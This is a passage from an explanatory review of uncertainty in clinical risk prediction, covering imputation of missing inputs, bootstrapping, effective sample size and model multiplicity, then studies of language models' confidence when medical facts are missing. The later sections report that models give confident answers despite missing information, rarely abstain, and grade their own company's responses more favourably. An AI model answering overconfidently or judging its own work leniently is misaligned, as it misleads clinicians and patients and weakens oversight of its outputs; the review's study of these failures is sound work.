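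Riley and colleagues apply the same reasoning to uncertainty from limited training data. Besides using the average, as in their biopsy example, they recommend checking what share of the plausible risks lies on each side of the threshold. They suggest that if 60% lie below it and 40% above, it may be worth getting more information before deciding.

### Filling in the missing value

Single imputation fills a gap in a patient's record with one value. If the developers fill in the most common value, the man gets a normal lactate, a risk of 8% and no treatment. If they fill in the average, which is 30% of the way from normal to high, a logistic regression gives about 14%. This is still below the average risk of 17.6% because the equation is curved. Either way, the screen shows the figure as if someone had measured the lactate. Lai, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware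 Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) that this hides the uncertainty of estimates near treatment thresholds, where it matters most.

Multiple imputation fills in the missing value many times, each time drawing at random from the values that are plausible given the patient's other features. In 100 draws, the man would have normal lactate about 70 times and high lactate about 30 times. The model runs on every draw, and the 100 results give the average of 17.6% and the spread around it. When several inputs are missing, a common algorithm, multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE), predicts each missing input from the others in turn and repeats the cycle so that the values in a draw are consistent with one another.

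The problems caused by single imputation can go unnoticed because it has little effect on average accuracy. *Predictive Uncertainty in Short-Term PV Forecasting under Missing Data* (2026) compared single and multiple imputation in solar power forecasts. Accuracy was similar, but single imputation produced 95% intervals that were too narrow, and multiple imputation corrected this. Gaps in the inputs for a new forecast added much more uncertainty than gaps in the training data. If the same is true in medicine, a hospital can't assume that a model built from nearly complete research records will be as reliable when used on the hospital's own incomplete records.

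Filling in missing values crudely can also bias the estimates. Lai and colleagues simulated clinic visits at which five measurements from chest scans were missing. Their model predicted only 81 events for every 100 that occurred when they gave every patient the population average, and 96 when they inferred the measurements from each patient's other features.

### When the absence of a test is informative

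Imputation usually assumes that values are missing at random, which is one of three standard categories listed in *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025). Values are missing completely at random if, for example, a laboratory drops some tubes. They are missing at random if the chance that they are missing depends only on recorded information, such as age. They are missing not at random if that chance also depends on the missing value itself, or on something unrecorded that is related to it.

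Barreñada and colleagues had to make this judgement about the blood marker CA125 in their ovarian tumour data, where missing values were related to the tumour's appearance on ultrasound. Their model's inputs included several ultrasound findings, so they thought it reasonable to assume that the values were missing at random, and inferred them from the other five inputs.

For the man with the infection, the assumption is more doubtful, because the 70% figure comes from patients who had a lactate test, and doctors tend to order one when a patient looks ill. If only 10% of untested patients have high lactate, his risk is 11.2%. Untested patients may also have looked better in ways nobody recorded. If their risk with normal lactate is 4% instead of 8%, his risk falls to 7.6%, below the threshold for treatment. But his record could be identical if he had collapsed on arrival and nobody had time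 for the test. If 60% of such patients have high lactate, his risk is about 27%.

Developers can add an input that records whether the patient had the test. The model can then learn, for instance, that untested patients tend to do better. But this pattern depends on how doctors decide whom to test, which Barreñada and colleagues note varies between hospitals and even between individual doctors. If a hospital starts to measure everyone's lactate, the new input will be the same for every patient and can no longer help distinguish between them.

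### Could the missing inputs change the decision?

*A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (Jin, Mazhude and colleagues, 2026) proposes feature sufficiency analysis, a way to decide whether a model needs more inputs for a particular patient. The method uses MICE to draw 100 sets of plausible values for the missing inputs and runs the model on each set. If all 100 risk estimates fall on the same side of the decision threshold, the available inputs are sufficient. For the man with unmeasured lactate, they would be sufficient with a threshold of 5% but not 10%.

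Jin and colleagues describe a sufficient prediction as one that stays the same whatever the missing values are. That description is slightly too strong, because a combination of values with a 1% probability has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 draws.

They tested the method on two random forests, models that average the results of many decision trees. One used 12 inputs to predict which heart surgery patients would need a ventilator for more than 24 hours. The other used 35 inputs to predict which outpatients in an American health survey would die within ten years. They hid each test patient's inputs, then revealed them one at a time, starting with the most informative. Half of the inputs or fewer were enough for 86% of the 1,848 surgical patients and 91% of the 2,689 outpatients.

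Jin and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages are best cases, because hospitals don't receive results in order of usefulness. In a more realistic version, they revealed the surgical patients' test results from the quickest to the slowest. About 75% of patients had a sufficient prediction without an ultrasound of the heart, a relatively slow and expensive test.

A prediction counts as sufficient if it matches the full model's prediction, even when the full model is wrong. Among the surgical patients whose inputs were sufficient early, the full model missed 31% of those who later needed long ventilation, and using half of the inputs would have produced the same errors sooner.

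The method also identified 233 outpatients who needed more than half of the inputs. For this group, even the full model had an AUC of 0.46, no better than chance, compared with 0.86 for all outpatients. One reason is that most of their risk estimates were close to the threshold of about 70%, which left little difference to rank them by. The reported results imply that about three quarters of the group died, the same surprisingly high share as in the whole survey sample. An estimate of about 70% was therefore fair for the group, but knowing which side of the threshold a person fell on was almost no help in predicting whether that person would die. The model's yes-or-no predictions were right for 54% of the group, while predicting death for everyone would have been right for about 75%. More tests would have settled the model's prediction for each of these patients, but the prediction still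 would not have been useful.

Jin and colleagues hid known test results and found that their imputed values matched them well. But doctors had chosen to order those tests, so this check can't measure how well the method works for patients whose doctors saw no need for testing.

### Methods that respond to missing inputs

Lai and colleagues use a formula instead of repeated draws. Their system estimates a likely value and a margin of error for each missing input, and carries both through the risk equation to produce a 90% interval. They applied it to 15,727 people who had a chest scan in a lung cancer screening trial. A radiologist can measure calcium in the heart's arteries on such a scan, and this measurement improves estimates of the risk of cardiovascular death. The system flagged a person for this reading only if the interval without it included the decision threshold, a ten-year risk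 of 5%.

This rule needed 55% fewer readings than measuring calcium in everyone whom a standard calculator put at intermediate risk. Its decisions were also slightly better, equivalent to correctly treating about one more person per 1,000. The people came from the training portion of the data, although for this test the system took its weights from published studies. In separate tests with missing inputs, the researchers removed values either completely at random or according to body mass index, so they didn't test what happens when doctors' unrecorded impressions determine which values are missing.

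*Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification* (Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from people with normal cognition and ignores missing inputs instead of filling them in. Its uncertainty score runs from 0, when the predicted probability of Alzheimer's is 0% or 100%, to 1, when it is 50%. The researchers raise the score when a type of data is missing, and by more if that type usually matters more to the prediction. The model gives no answer if the score exceeds 0.9, which for a patient with complete data means a probability between about 32% and 68%.

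| Rule, tested on 882 brain scans | Share answered | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100% | 86.2% |
| Abstain using the original score | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| Abstain using the score adjusted for missing data | 85.7% | 90.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from abstention itself. The adjustment adds 0.7 points of accuracy, and some of that may be due to answering fewer cases. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues call the gain modest and suggest that it could be larger elsewhere, because spinal fluid markers were the only type of data often missing from their records.

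The score also has a more basic problem as a guide to risk estimates, because it is high for any probability near 50%, however much data supports that probability. Abstaining when it is high may make sense for a diagnosis, since another test might reveal the right answer, but for a prognosis it would mean treating chance variation as a lack of knowledge.

In *Evidential Fusion Network for Multimodal Survival Prediction under Missing Modalities*, Xing, Mo and colleagues (2026) estimate survival from images of tumour tissue and data on gene activity. Each source contributes an estimate and a strength of evidence. A missing source has a strength of zero, so it doesn't affect the estimate but lowers the total strength. The system gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of survival. For kidney cancer, the c-index was 0.80 with both sources, 0.80 with images alone and 0.69 with gene data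 alone, so losing the images mattered much more than losing the gene data. Xing and colleagues report good accuracy and calibration on four cancers, but not how far apart the bounds are, so it is hard to judge whether the bounds would help a doctor.

Conformal methods can also account for missing values. Their coverage guarantee holds only on average, so intervals could be too wide for patients with complete records and too narrow for those with several missing inputs. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (2025) aims for the right coverage within each pattern of missing values. Finding enough comparable past cases is difficult, and one existing method can produce uselessly wide intervals for a nearly complete record when most past records have many gaps. In simulations with 1,023 patterns and 20% of values missing, the new method's coverage was more stable, and its intervals were 10.7%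 narrower on average than those of another existing method.

### If the developers had studied other patients

An estimate can be unreliable even when every input is present, because it depends on which past patients the developers happened to study. This problem affects different people from those with borderline risks. Jin and colleagues used a standard measure to find the patients with the least stable predictions, and these patients overlapped little with their hard group.

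Riley and colleagues used simulated data, where the true risks are known, to illustrate the problem. They built models from samples of 50 to 5,000 people, using one input that affected the outcome and ten that were noise. They applied the models to nine people with true risks from 10% to 90%. With the smaller samples, the plausible estimates for one person often ranged from 0% to 100%.

Developers of a real model have only one sample, so they imitate the others by bootstrapping:

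1. Draw patients at random from the original sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some patients appear several times and others not at all.
2. Build a new model from this sample, repeating every step used for the original model, including the choice of inputs if the data determined it.
3. Use the new model to estimate the risk of the patient in question.
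4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times. The middle 95% of the estimates is the patient's interval.

Riley and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions to obtain the interval from 8% to 58% for the heart attack patient with an estimated risk of 24%. Only 35 of the 500 patients in that model's data had died, so a few more or fewer deaths among patients of one type could change its estimates considerably.

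Ensor's *Harnessing uncertainty in clinical prediction models using Stata* gives a more extreme case from a model of kidney injury in intensive care. One patient's estimated risk was 25%, but the bootstrap estimates ranged from 0% to 82.5%. In another example, ten samples of 100 patients produced very different models. Only four included creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and its estimated effect in those models ranged from 10 to 53, compared with about 3 in a large sample. Ensor also cites a review that found 73% of published models had too few patients.

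The bootstrap models all use records from the same hospital, the same definitions and the same type of algorithm, so the interval can't reflect errors they all share. Riley and colleagues warn that if a model is badly calibrated, the interval describes the uncertainty of a wrong estimate.

Data from new patients can expose such errors. In a study of breast cancer recurrence that Riley and colleagues discuss, the model estimated a 20% risk for some women, but the 95% interval for that group's actual risk was about 25% to 45%. But such an interval is the same for everyone with the same estimate, so it can't identify a woman whose estimate is less reliable because few patients in the training data were like her.

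### Effective sample size

Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, convert the uncertainty of an estimate into a number of patients. Suppose that instead of using a model, researchers had simply observed a group of people with exactly this patient's features and counted the deaths. The effective sample size is the number of people they would have needed for an equally precise estimate:

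$$N^{*} = \frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}$$

Here *p̂* is the estimated risk, and Var(*p̂*) is the variance of that estimate, which developers can calculate from bootstrap models. For the heart attack patient with a risk of 24%, the interval from 8% to 58% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.13. The effective sample size is therefore 0.24 × 0.76 / 0.13², or about 11. Although the developers had 500 patients, this patient's estimate is only as precise as one from 11 people exactly like them.

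Thomassen and colleagues give another example from a study of 1,214 heart attack patients, 28 of whom were in shock when they reached hospital. In a model that used age and shock, the effective sample size for those 28 was between 22 and 56. Telling a patient in shock that the estimate came from a study of 1,214 people would be true, but it would mislead them about how much data supports the estimate.

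*Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues, 2025) also applies the method to machine learning models. The researchers built five models to predict death after a heart attack, using data from the same 23,034 American patients, and tested them on patients from other countries.

| Model | AUC in other countries | Median effective sample size | Lowest |
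|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 2,532 | 12 |
| Elastic net (a regression that shrinks weak effects) | 0.82 | 1,930 | 59 |
| XGBoost (a sequence of decision trees) | 0.82 | 353 | 3 |
| Neural network | 0.82 | 193 | 2 |
| Random forest | 0.82 | 4 | 1 |

The AUCs are almost identical, but the typical estimate from the logistic regression is as precise as one based on 2,532 similar patients, compared with four for the random forest. The comparison may be a little unfair to the random forest, since the researchers used its default settings to save computing time. Still, a hospital that compared only the AUCs would have no reason to avoid the random forest.

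The effective sample size isn't a count of real patients. For some people with a very low risk, the logistic regression gave an effective sample size larger than the 23,034 patients in the study, with a maximum of 63,125. This happens because the formula divides by the variance of the estimate, which becomes tiny when a model estimates a risk close to zero with little uncertainty.

The effective sample size also assumes that the model is correct, which can make a worse model look better supported. When Thomassen and colleagues removed shock from their small model and left only age, the effective sample size for patients in shock rose sharply, because the model now treated them like the many other patients of their age. But shock greatly increases the risk of death, so the new estimates were more precise and further from the truth. The 2025 paper suggests telling patients that a figure is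 effectively based on a certain number of people of similar age and with similar illnesses, and gives "but were any of them women?" as a possible reply. The effective sample size can't be used to answer that question if sex isn't one of the model's inputs.

### If another team had built the model

Bootstrapping holds fixed the choices that Barreñada and colleagues varied in their study of ovarian tumours. They began with the model they would have preferred, a logistic regression, and changed three things besides the sample:

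- **The method:** 33 versions, which differed in the algorithm, the selection of inputs and the treatment of measurements such as age.
- **The data:** six versions, which differed in how they defined tumour size and solid tissue and how they handled missing values.
- **The hospital:** Leuven, Rome or Malmö.

This gives 594 combinations. For each sample size, the researchers trained every combination on 100 random samples, producing 59,400 models, and applied them all to 100 women from Leuven. The table gives the results for models trained on 10,000 patients. A patient's range is the middle 95% of her estimates. The last column is the average share of models that differed from the majority on whether a patient's risk reached 10%, a common threshold for referral to a specialist surgeon.

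| What varied | Average AUC | Average range per patient | Models disagreeing with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sample | 0.93 | 4 points | 1% |
| Sample, method, data and hospital | 0.93 | 39 points | 11% |

Increasing the training sample from 400 to 10,000 patients reduced disagreement from 6% to 1% when the sample alone varied, but only from 12% to 11% when everything varied. These figures are averages, and patients differed widely. The range was about 5 points for the most stable patient and almost the whole scale for the least stable. The average AUC stayed between 0.92 and 0.93 throughout, so it did not reflect the disagreement or the differences between patients.

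Not every hospital should expect the 39 points. All 100 test patients came from Leuven, so two thirds of the models had been trained on patients from another city, and a hospital that builds its own model would avoid that source of variation. The large training sets were synthetic, generated from about 1,000 real patients per hospital. But every model started from the same six candidate inputs, and independent teams would probably have chosen different ones and produced estimates that varied more. Barreñada and colleagues believe they probably underestimated the full uncertainty.

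They argue that hospitals can still justify using such a model if it leads to better decisions on average than they would make without it, even if an equally useful model would recommend a different treatment for some patients. Their results support this for a typical model, since the median model improved decisions. But when everything varied, some models were worse than referring all women or none, so a hospital can't assume that a plausible-looking model is useful.

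The argument is convincing for a hospital that has tested its model, but less helpful to a woman whose estimated risk is 8% on one good model and 25% on another. Barreñada and colleagues accept this and say that models should inform decisions but not dictate them.

### When a model should give no estimate

Riley and colleagues say that a wide interval around an estimate can justify a doctor and patient deciding together not to use the model. They don't propose a maximum width, because the same interval can matter to one person and not to another. In their example, a man has an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he is 85 and has several other illnesses, he might decide that even 10% is too low to justify a biopsy. A healthy 40-year-old with the same estimate might want more tests before deciding.

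When a model abstains, clinicians can sometimes gather more information. In the chemotherapy study that Riley and colleagues cite, the researchers set a 20% threshold for the risk of needing urgent care. If a patient's interval included 20%, they recommended getting more information before classifying the patient as high or low risk. This is of little use if nothing more can be measured, in which case the average is still the best figure to act on.

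Barreñada and colleagues suggest a simpler rule as a starting point: give no estimate if the effective sample size is below 10. This rule would exclude most of the random forest's estimates in the heart attack study, where the median effective sample size was four. The heart attack patient with an effective sample size of about 11 would just pass.

The rule can detect only uncertainty from sampling, as its authors acknowledge. In the ovarian cancer study, sampling alone produced an average range of 4 points, which for a woman with an estimated risk of 20% corresponds to an effective sample size of about 1,500. Her estimate would easily pass the rule, even though it might have been very different if another team had built the model.

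## Tests of language models: confidence when clinical facts are missing

Suppose a doctor describes the man with the serious infection to a chatbot and asks for his risk of dying within 30 days. The description leaves out his lactate level, which nobody has measured. Unlike a prediction model that uses lactate, a language model can answer without a value for it. If the doctor hasn't thought of lactate, any warning has to come from the model's reply, which could include a question about lactate, a refusal to give a figure or a statement of low confidence.

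### How to get a confidence figure from a language model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it to write a number next to its answer. Some researchers ask for words instead. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt includes the model's earlier answer and offers ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0% to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%).

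Researchers can also use the probabilities from which the model builds its text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a score. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read the scores of the option letters at the point where the model answers, and convert them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\ell_j}}$$

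Here *ℓ_k* is the score of option *k*, and *K* is the number of options. If options A to D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the probability of A is about 61%. If the question is whether a patient will die and the options are "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes" is a risk estimate. The method works only if the company that runs the model discloses the scores, which OpenAI doesn't do for its reasoning models.

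Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers are the same, the confidence estimate is 80%.

A model's token probability and the number it writes can disagree because they measure different things. The token probability measures how strongly the model favours one answer over the others. The model generates the written number as it does any other text, and models tend to reuse a few familiar numbers. *TRIAGE* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models from 2025 wrote estimates of the risk of death for 3,228 hospital patients without reasoning first. Seven values accounted for 75% of the estimates from gpt-oss-120b and 87% of those from Qwen3-14B.

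A model can make the same mistake every time, so getting similar answers to a repeated question doesn't show that they are accurate. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Sol three times to estimate how long each cancer patient in the MSK-CHORD dataset survived. A patient's three estimates typically differed by only about three months, but the average error was more than two years for lung cancer and more than five for prostate cancer. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), which tested how models interpret words for probability, also found that consistency and calibration were only loosely related.

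### When the right answer is missing from the options

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. For each question, the models had to give an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1.

The first experiment kept the questions the same and varied the prompt. One version had no warning. The mildest warning was "Some clinical details may be incomplete". A stronger one mentioned ambiguous or partly missing information, and the strongest said that the information might not be enough for a definite diagnosis and asked for a cautious answer in case of doubt.

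In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted this as the only right choice. The table shows the results for the original questions without a warning and for the altered questions. Confident errors are wrong answers with a stated confidence above 80%, shown as a share of all questions.

| Model and release year | Accuracy, original | Average confidence, original | Confident errors, original | Chose "insufficient information", altered | Confident errors, altered |
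|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 83% | 81% | 3% | 19% | 19% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 78% | 91% | 18% | 38% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 71% | 90% | 25% | 37% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3-8B (2024) | 75% | 91% | 22% | 16% | 83% |
| Mistral-7B (2024) | 50% | 99% | 50% | 24% | 76% |

GPT-5 was nearly calibrated on the original questions, with an expected calibration error of 0.04. On the altered questions, it picked a wrong option 81% of the time, more often than GPT-4o. But its average confidence fell from 81% to 69%, while GPT-4o's fell from 91% to 86%. About a quarter of GPT-5's wrong answers came with confidence above 80%, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o would therefore be safer for someone who reads only the answers, but GPT-5 would be safer for someone who ignores answers with confidence of 80% or less.

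The two smallest models wrote confidence figures far above their token probabilities. On the altered questions, LLaMA-3's written confidence averaged 97%, but the average token probability of its answers was 28%. The minimum is 25% for a model that picks the likeliest of four letters, so LLaMA-3's probabilities were spread almost evenly across the options. For Mistral, the figures were 99.8% and 66%. LLaMA-3's results need some caution, because the paper reports confident errors on 82.8% of the altered questions but errors of any kind on only 79.8%, which is impossible.

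Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude from both experiments that the models' confidence doesn't respond to missing information. The first experiment can't support this, because adding a warning to the prompt removes no facts. Accuracy hardly changed, with GPT-5 answering 82% to 84% of questions correctly across the prompts. A calibrated model that still gets 83% of the answers right should report about 83% confidence. GPT-5's confidence moved from 81% to 80% under the strongest warning, which seems reasonable.

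The second experiment has a different problem, because removing the right option doesn't remove any evidence. For example, if researchers delete "vitamin C" from the options for a question about which vitamin prevents scurvy, a well-informed person still knows the answer and can see that it isn't listed. "Insufficient information" is then false, strictly speaking, since the question contains everything needed to answer it. Some models may have rejected it for that reason and picked the closest remaining option. "None of the other answers is correct" would have been a fairer replacement, and Afrasyab (2026) used that wording in a similar test in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*.

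The experiment still reveals a fault, because a model that knows the answer is vitamin C should not report high confidence in vitamin D, whatever the other options are. But the 19% figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-5 would notice that a patient's record lacked an important test result.

### When facts are missing from the case

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test by deleting facts from patient descriptions. They took questions from American medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private collection, and had GPT-4.1-mini find and remove the details needed to reach the right answer. They also made versions of both the original and altered questions that added an option to abstain.

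The study measured uncertainty with a conformal method. For each question, the method selects the options that the model rates as plausible, with a cutoff chosen so that the selection contains the right answer at least 90% of the time. The model is considered confident if only one option is selected and uncertain if four or five are. Deleting essential facts made the selections only a little larger. Adding an option to abstain enlarged them much more, even when the question was complete. Ideally, a model's uncertainty would depend more on the facts than on the format of the question. Part of the abstention effect may be mechanical, though, because an extra option allows a larger selection.

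Human reviewers then checked a sample of the altered questions. They thought abstaining was medically appropriate in 78% of the sample, but the models abstained in only 13% of those cases. When the models did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time.

A model that abstained at random would have been right about 78% of the time, because that share of the questions called for abstention. The 71% is therefore weak evidence for Machcha and colleagues' interpretation that the models rarely abstain without good reason. The sample was probably also very small. The percentages exactly match a set of 49 questions, 38 of which called for abstention, with the models abstaining on seven and doing so correctly on five. Seven abstentions are too few to judge whether the models chose the right moments. The low rate of abstention is clearer, because even with a generous allowance for chance, the models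 answered most of the 38 questions on which they should have abstained.

In a real conversation, unlike on an exam, a model can ask for missing information. Afrasyab tested how Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, all current in mid-2026, respond when information is missing. He took 50 medical conversations from HealthBench, a public test set, and cut off the second half of the user's last message in each. A response passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. It failed if it gave a definite answer as though nothing were missing.

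Whether a response passed depended heavily on who graded it. Afrasyab had the same four models grade all 200 responses, and had three doctors, including himself, grade 50 of them without knowing which model had written each one.

| Judge of the 50 responses | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Average of the four language models | 76% |
| First independent doctor | 52% |
| Second independent doctor | 70% |
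| Majority of the three doctors | 54% |

Models from 2026 gave an overconfident answer nearly half the time as judged by a majority of the doctors, but about a quarter of the time as judged by the models themselves. The models also tended to judge responses from their own company's model more favorably, and excluding those votes changed which model seemed least often overconfident. Studies that use a language model as the only judge may therefore report too few failures.

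The prompts were cut crudely. The 50 responses came from 33 prompts, and Afrasyab found that 24 of these stopped mid-word, 14 could still be answered safely and seven were clerical tasks such as rewriting a text. The mid-word cuts probably made the test easier, since a broken message is an obvious hint that something is missing. The models did no better on the 28 responses where clinical facts were truly missing, and only half of these responses passed by the doctors' majority verdict. The two independent doctors also disagreed by 18 points overall, so even human judgement gives only a rough failure rate.

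Another study supplied facts in stages, as they would emerge in a hospital. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 29 standard cases during 2025 to 21 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash. All the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they were poor at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the facts so far. High accuracy on complete cases therefore doesn't show that a model handles the early stage well, when several explanations are still possible.

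*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) criticises most work on calibration for giving each question a fixed amount of evidence. Such tests can show whether a model is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, but not whether its confidence would fall if someone removed a blood result and rise again if they put it back.

### Estimates of death and survival

All these tests used questions with a right answer. Other studies asked language models for risk and survival estimates.

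In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for such estimates in March 2026, when it was running GPT-5.3 Instant. They gave it the records of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died in hospital. Each record had 18 measurements, with none missing. They compared the results with those of a prediction model trained on 1,016 other patients from the same hospitals.

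The language model ranked the patients fairly well, with an AUC of 0.87 compared with 0.91 for the prediction model. The researchers did not test calibration, but their results are enough to check it. With the plainest prompt, the language model gave about 237 patients a risk of 50% or more, and 83 of them (35%) died. It gave about 149 patients a risk of 86% or more, and 44% of them died.

Changing the prompt also changed the risk estimates. One version included examples of earlier patients, all of whom had died. With that prompt, the model gave a risk of 50% or more to about 300 of the 435 patients, although the AUC stayed almost the same. The examples probably made death seem more common than it was. The same could happen when a doctor mentions a similar patient who died and then asks about the current one.

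Kuo and colleagues interpret the outputs as relative scores rather than calibrated risks, partly because their prompt asked for the "relative" likelihood of death. The ranking is still useful under that interpretation, but the numbers look like probabilities, and a family told "86%" would have no reason to take it as anything else.

GPT-5.6-Sol was also too pessimistic about cancer patients. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that its average predicted survival matched actual survival best over the first three years in MSK-CHORD and the first five in Providence, a private dataset. After that, the model increasingly underestimated survival for nearly all types of cancer. They also used D-calibration, a test of the whole predicted survival curve. If the curves are right, about a tenth of patients should die while their predicted chance of still being alive is between 90% and 100%, another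 tenth while it is between 80% and 90%, and so on. The model failed this test in most cases. According to the paper's results section, it failed for all five cancers in both datasets, but according to the discussion, it passed for colorectal and prostate cancer in Providence.

The Providence data came from private records that could not have been in the model's training material, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the outcomes. But the researchers used another language model to extract the facts from doctors' notes, and any mistakes it made would add to the errors.

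Having several models discuss a case doesn't seem to correct the pessimism. *AI swarms overestimate ICU mortality risk* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a preprint from September 2026 in which groups of language models estimated the risk of death in intensive care and could then revise their estimates. In tests on two sets of 1,607 cases, revision raised the average estimated risk by 8 percentage points in one set and 5 in the other. Of the 761 revisions that moved a patient across the decision threshold, 757 were towards predicting death. Revision did not clearly improve the ranking of patients. The revised answers listed more supporting evidence than answers from a simpler voting system, but included opposing evidence less often, by 22 and 7 percentage points.

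These results don't fully support the title. Yesil doesn't compare the estimates with the number of patients who died, so the groups' first estimates may have been too low and their revisions closer to the truth. The ranking of patients couldn't show whether this happened. The one-sided revisions and the neglect of opposing evidence are still good reasons not to treat a second round of discussion as a check on the first.

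*Large-Language-Model Mortality Risk Stratification in the Intensive Care Unit* had already reported poor calibration in older language models. It compared them with the Apache II score and described their results as promising, but concluded that calibration had to improve before hospitals could use them.

### Why the models may be overconfident

Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that training is the cause. Language models learn to predict the next token in existing text, then practise on tasks that nearly always have an answer. Exam questions in the training data come with solutions and hardly ever with a note that a crucial test result is missing, so the model learns to produce an answer. This explanation fits the results on altered questions, but the researchers couldn't test it because they didn't train any models.

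A related explanation is that the usual way of grading models rewards guessing. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right gains a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a point on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Machcha and colleagues note that leading medical tests such as MedQA and MedMCQA measure accuracy but not whether the model should have withheld its answer. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the one that guesses.

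Companies also train chatbots on which answers people prefer. If those people like a confident tone and can't easily check the facts, the training will reward confidence whether or not it is justified. This is plausible, but the studies described here don't compare the same model before and after such training, so they don't show how much it contributes to unjustified confidence.

*TRIAGE* points out that risk estimates are also difficult because medical records contain outcomes but no true probabilities. A record can show that a patient died, but not that the patient's risk of death had been 30%. A model trained to write the outcome as a number would learn to write only 0% or 100%.

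One way around this is to score the model's estimates with a rule, such as the Brier score, that gives the lowest average penalty when the estimate matches the true probability. If 20% of patients like this one die, always estimating 20% gives an average penalty of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for always estimating 0% and 0.25 for always estimating 50%. *TRIAGE* accepts that training with such a rule can work, but notes that the model can learn only from the numbers it writes, and that at first it writes the same few numbers for most patients.

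### What changes to the prompt achieve

The easiest remedy is to add a warning. In the 500-question experiment, the strongest warning cut GPT-4o's confident errors from 18% to 13% of the questions and GPT-4o-mini's from 25% to 16%, with little change in accuracy. The same warning made almost no difference to LLaMA-3 and Mistral. GPT-5 made so few confident errors on these questions that there was little to improve.

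Asking a model to reason step by step has mixed effects. In Machcha's study, it barely changed how often the models abstained, and the Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their built-in reasoning switched on. In the study of patients with bleeding in the brain, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the share of survivors given a risk of death of 50% or more from 44% to 35%. But among the patients who died, the number given a risk below 50% rose from three to nine.

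An option to abstain lets the model give the right response, but the 13% suggests that the option isn't enough by itself. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* goes further and trains models to judge the evidence before they answer. Its researchers prepared many versions of each problem, with different combinations of facts ranging from almost none to all of them. They measured confidence as the probability that the model would answer instead of asking for more information. After training, this probability rose with the amount of evidence. For the man with the infection, it should therefore be lower when his lactate is missing, which is what the doctor needs.

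### CURA

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, also change the training, but for models that produce a risk estimate directly instead of writing it as text. CURA stands for Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment, and it works as follows:

1. Train a language model on hospital notes to predict an outcome, such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. Then stop changing it, and use it to turn each note into a list of numbers that summarises the note.
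2. Train several small classifiers on these summaries and average their risk estimates.
3. While training the classifiers, penalise estimates whose uncertainty doesn't match their error. The uncertainty score is 0 for a risk of 0% or 100% and 1 for a risk of 50%. If a patient with an estimated risk of 1% dies, the penalty is large.
4. Find the earlier patients with the most similar summaries and calculate how many of them had the event. Penalise estimates that are far from this rate, and do so more heavily when the similar patients had mixed outcomes.

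The last step partly addresses the lack of true probabilities. If three of the ten most similar patients died, the training pulls the estimate towards 30% as well as towards the patient's own outcome, which is 0% if they survived or 100% if they died.

The researchers tested CURA on notes from MIMIC-IV, a database from a single American medical centre. They used BioGPT and two other medical language models, all much smaller and older than the models behind current chatbots. The data agreement prevented them from sending the notes to companies such as OpenAI. With BioGPT, CURA improved the Brier score on all five tasks, and the AUC rose slightly or stayed the same. For death within seven days, it rose from 0.85 to 0.89.

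Calibration does improve, but from a very low level. The table gives Brier scores for the three tasks whose event rates are clear, and lower scores are better. The third column gives the score of a model that ignores the notes and assigns every patient the average risk. This score equals the event rate times one minus the event rate.

| Event | Event rate | Same risk for everyone | BioGPT without the two penalties | BioGPT with CURA |
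|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.88% | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 2.87% | 0.028 | 0.064 | 0.038 |
| Discharge within 12 hours of admission | 0.74% | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.010 |

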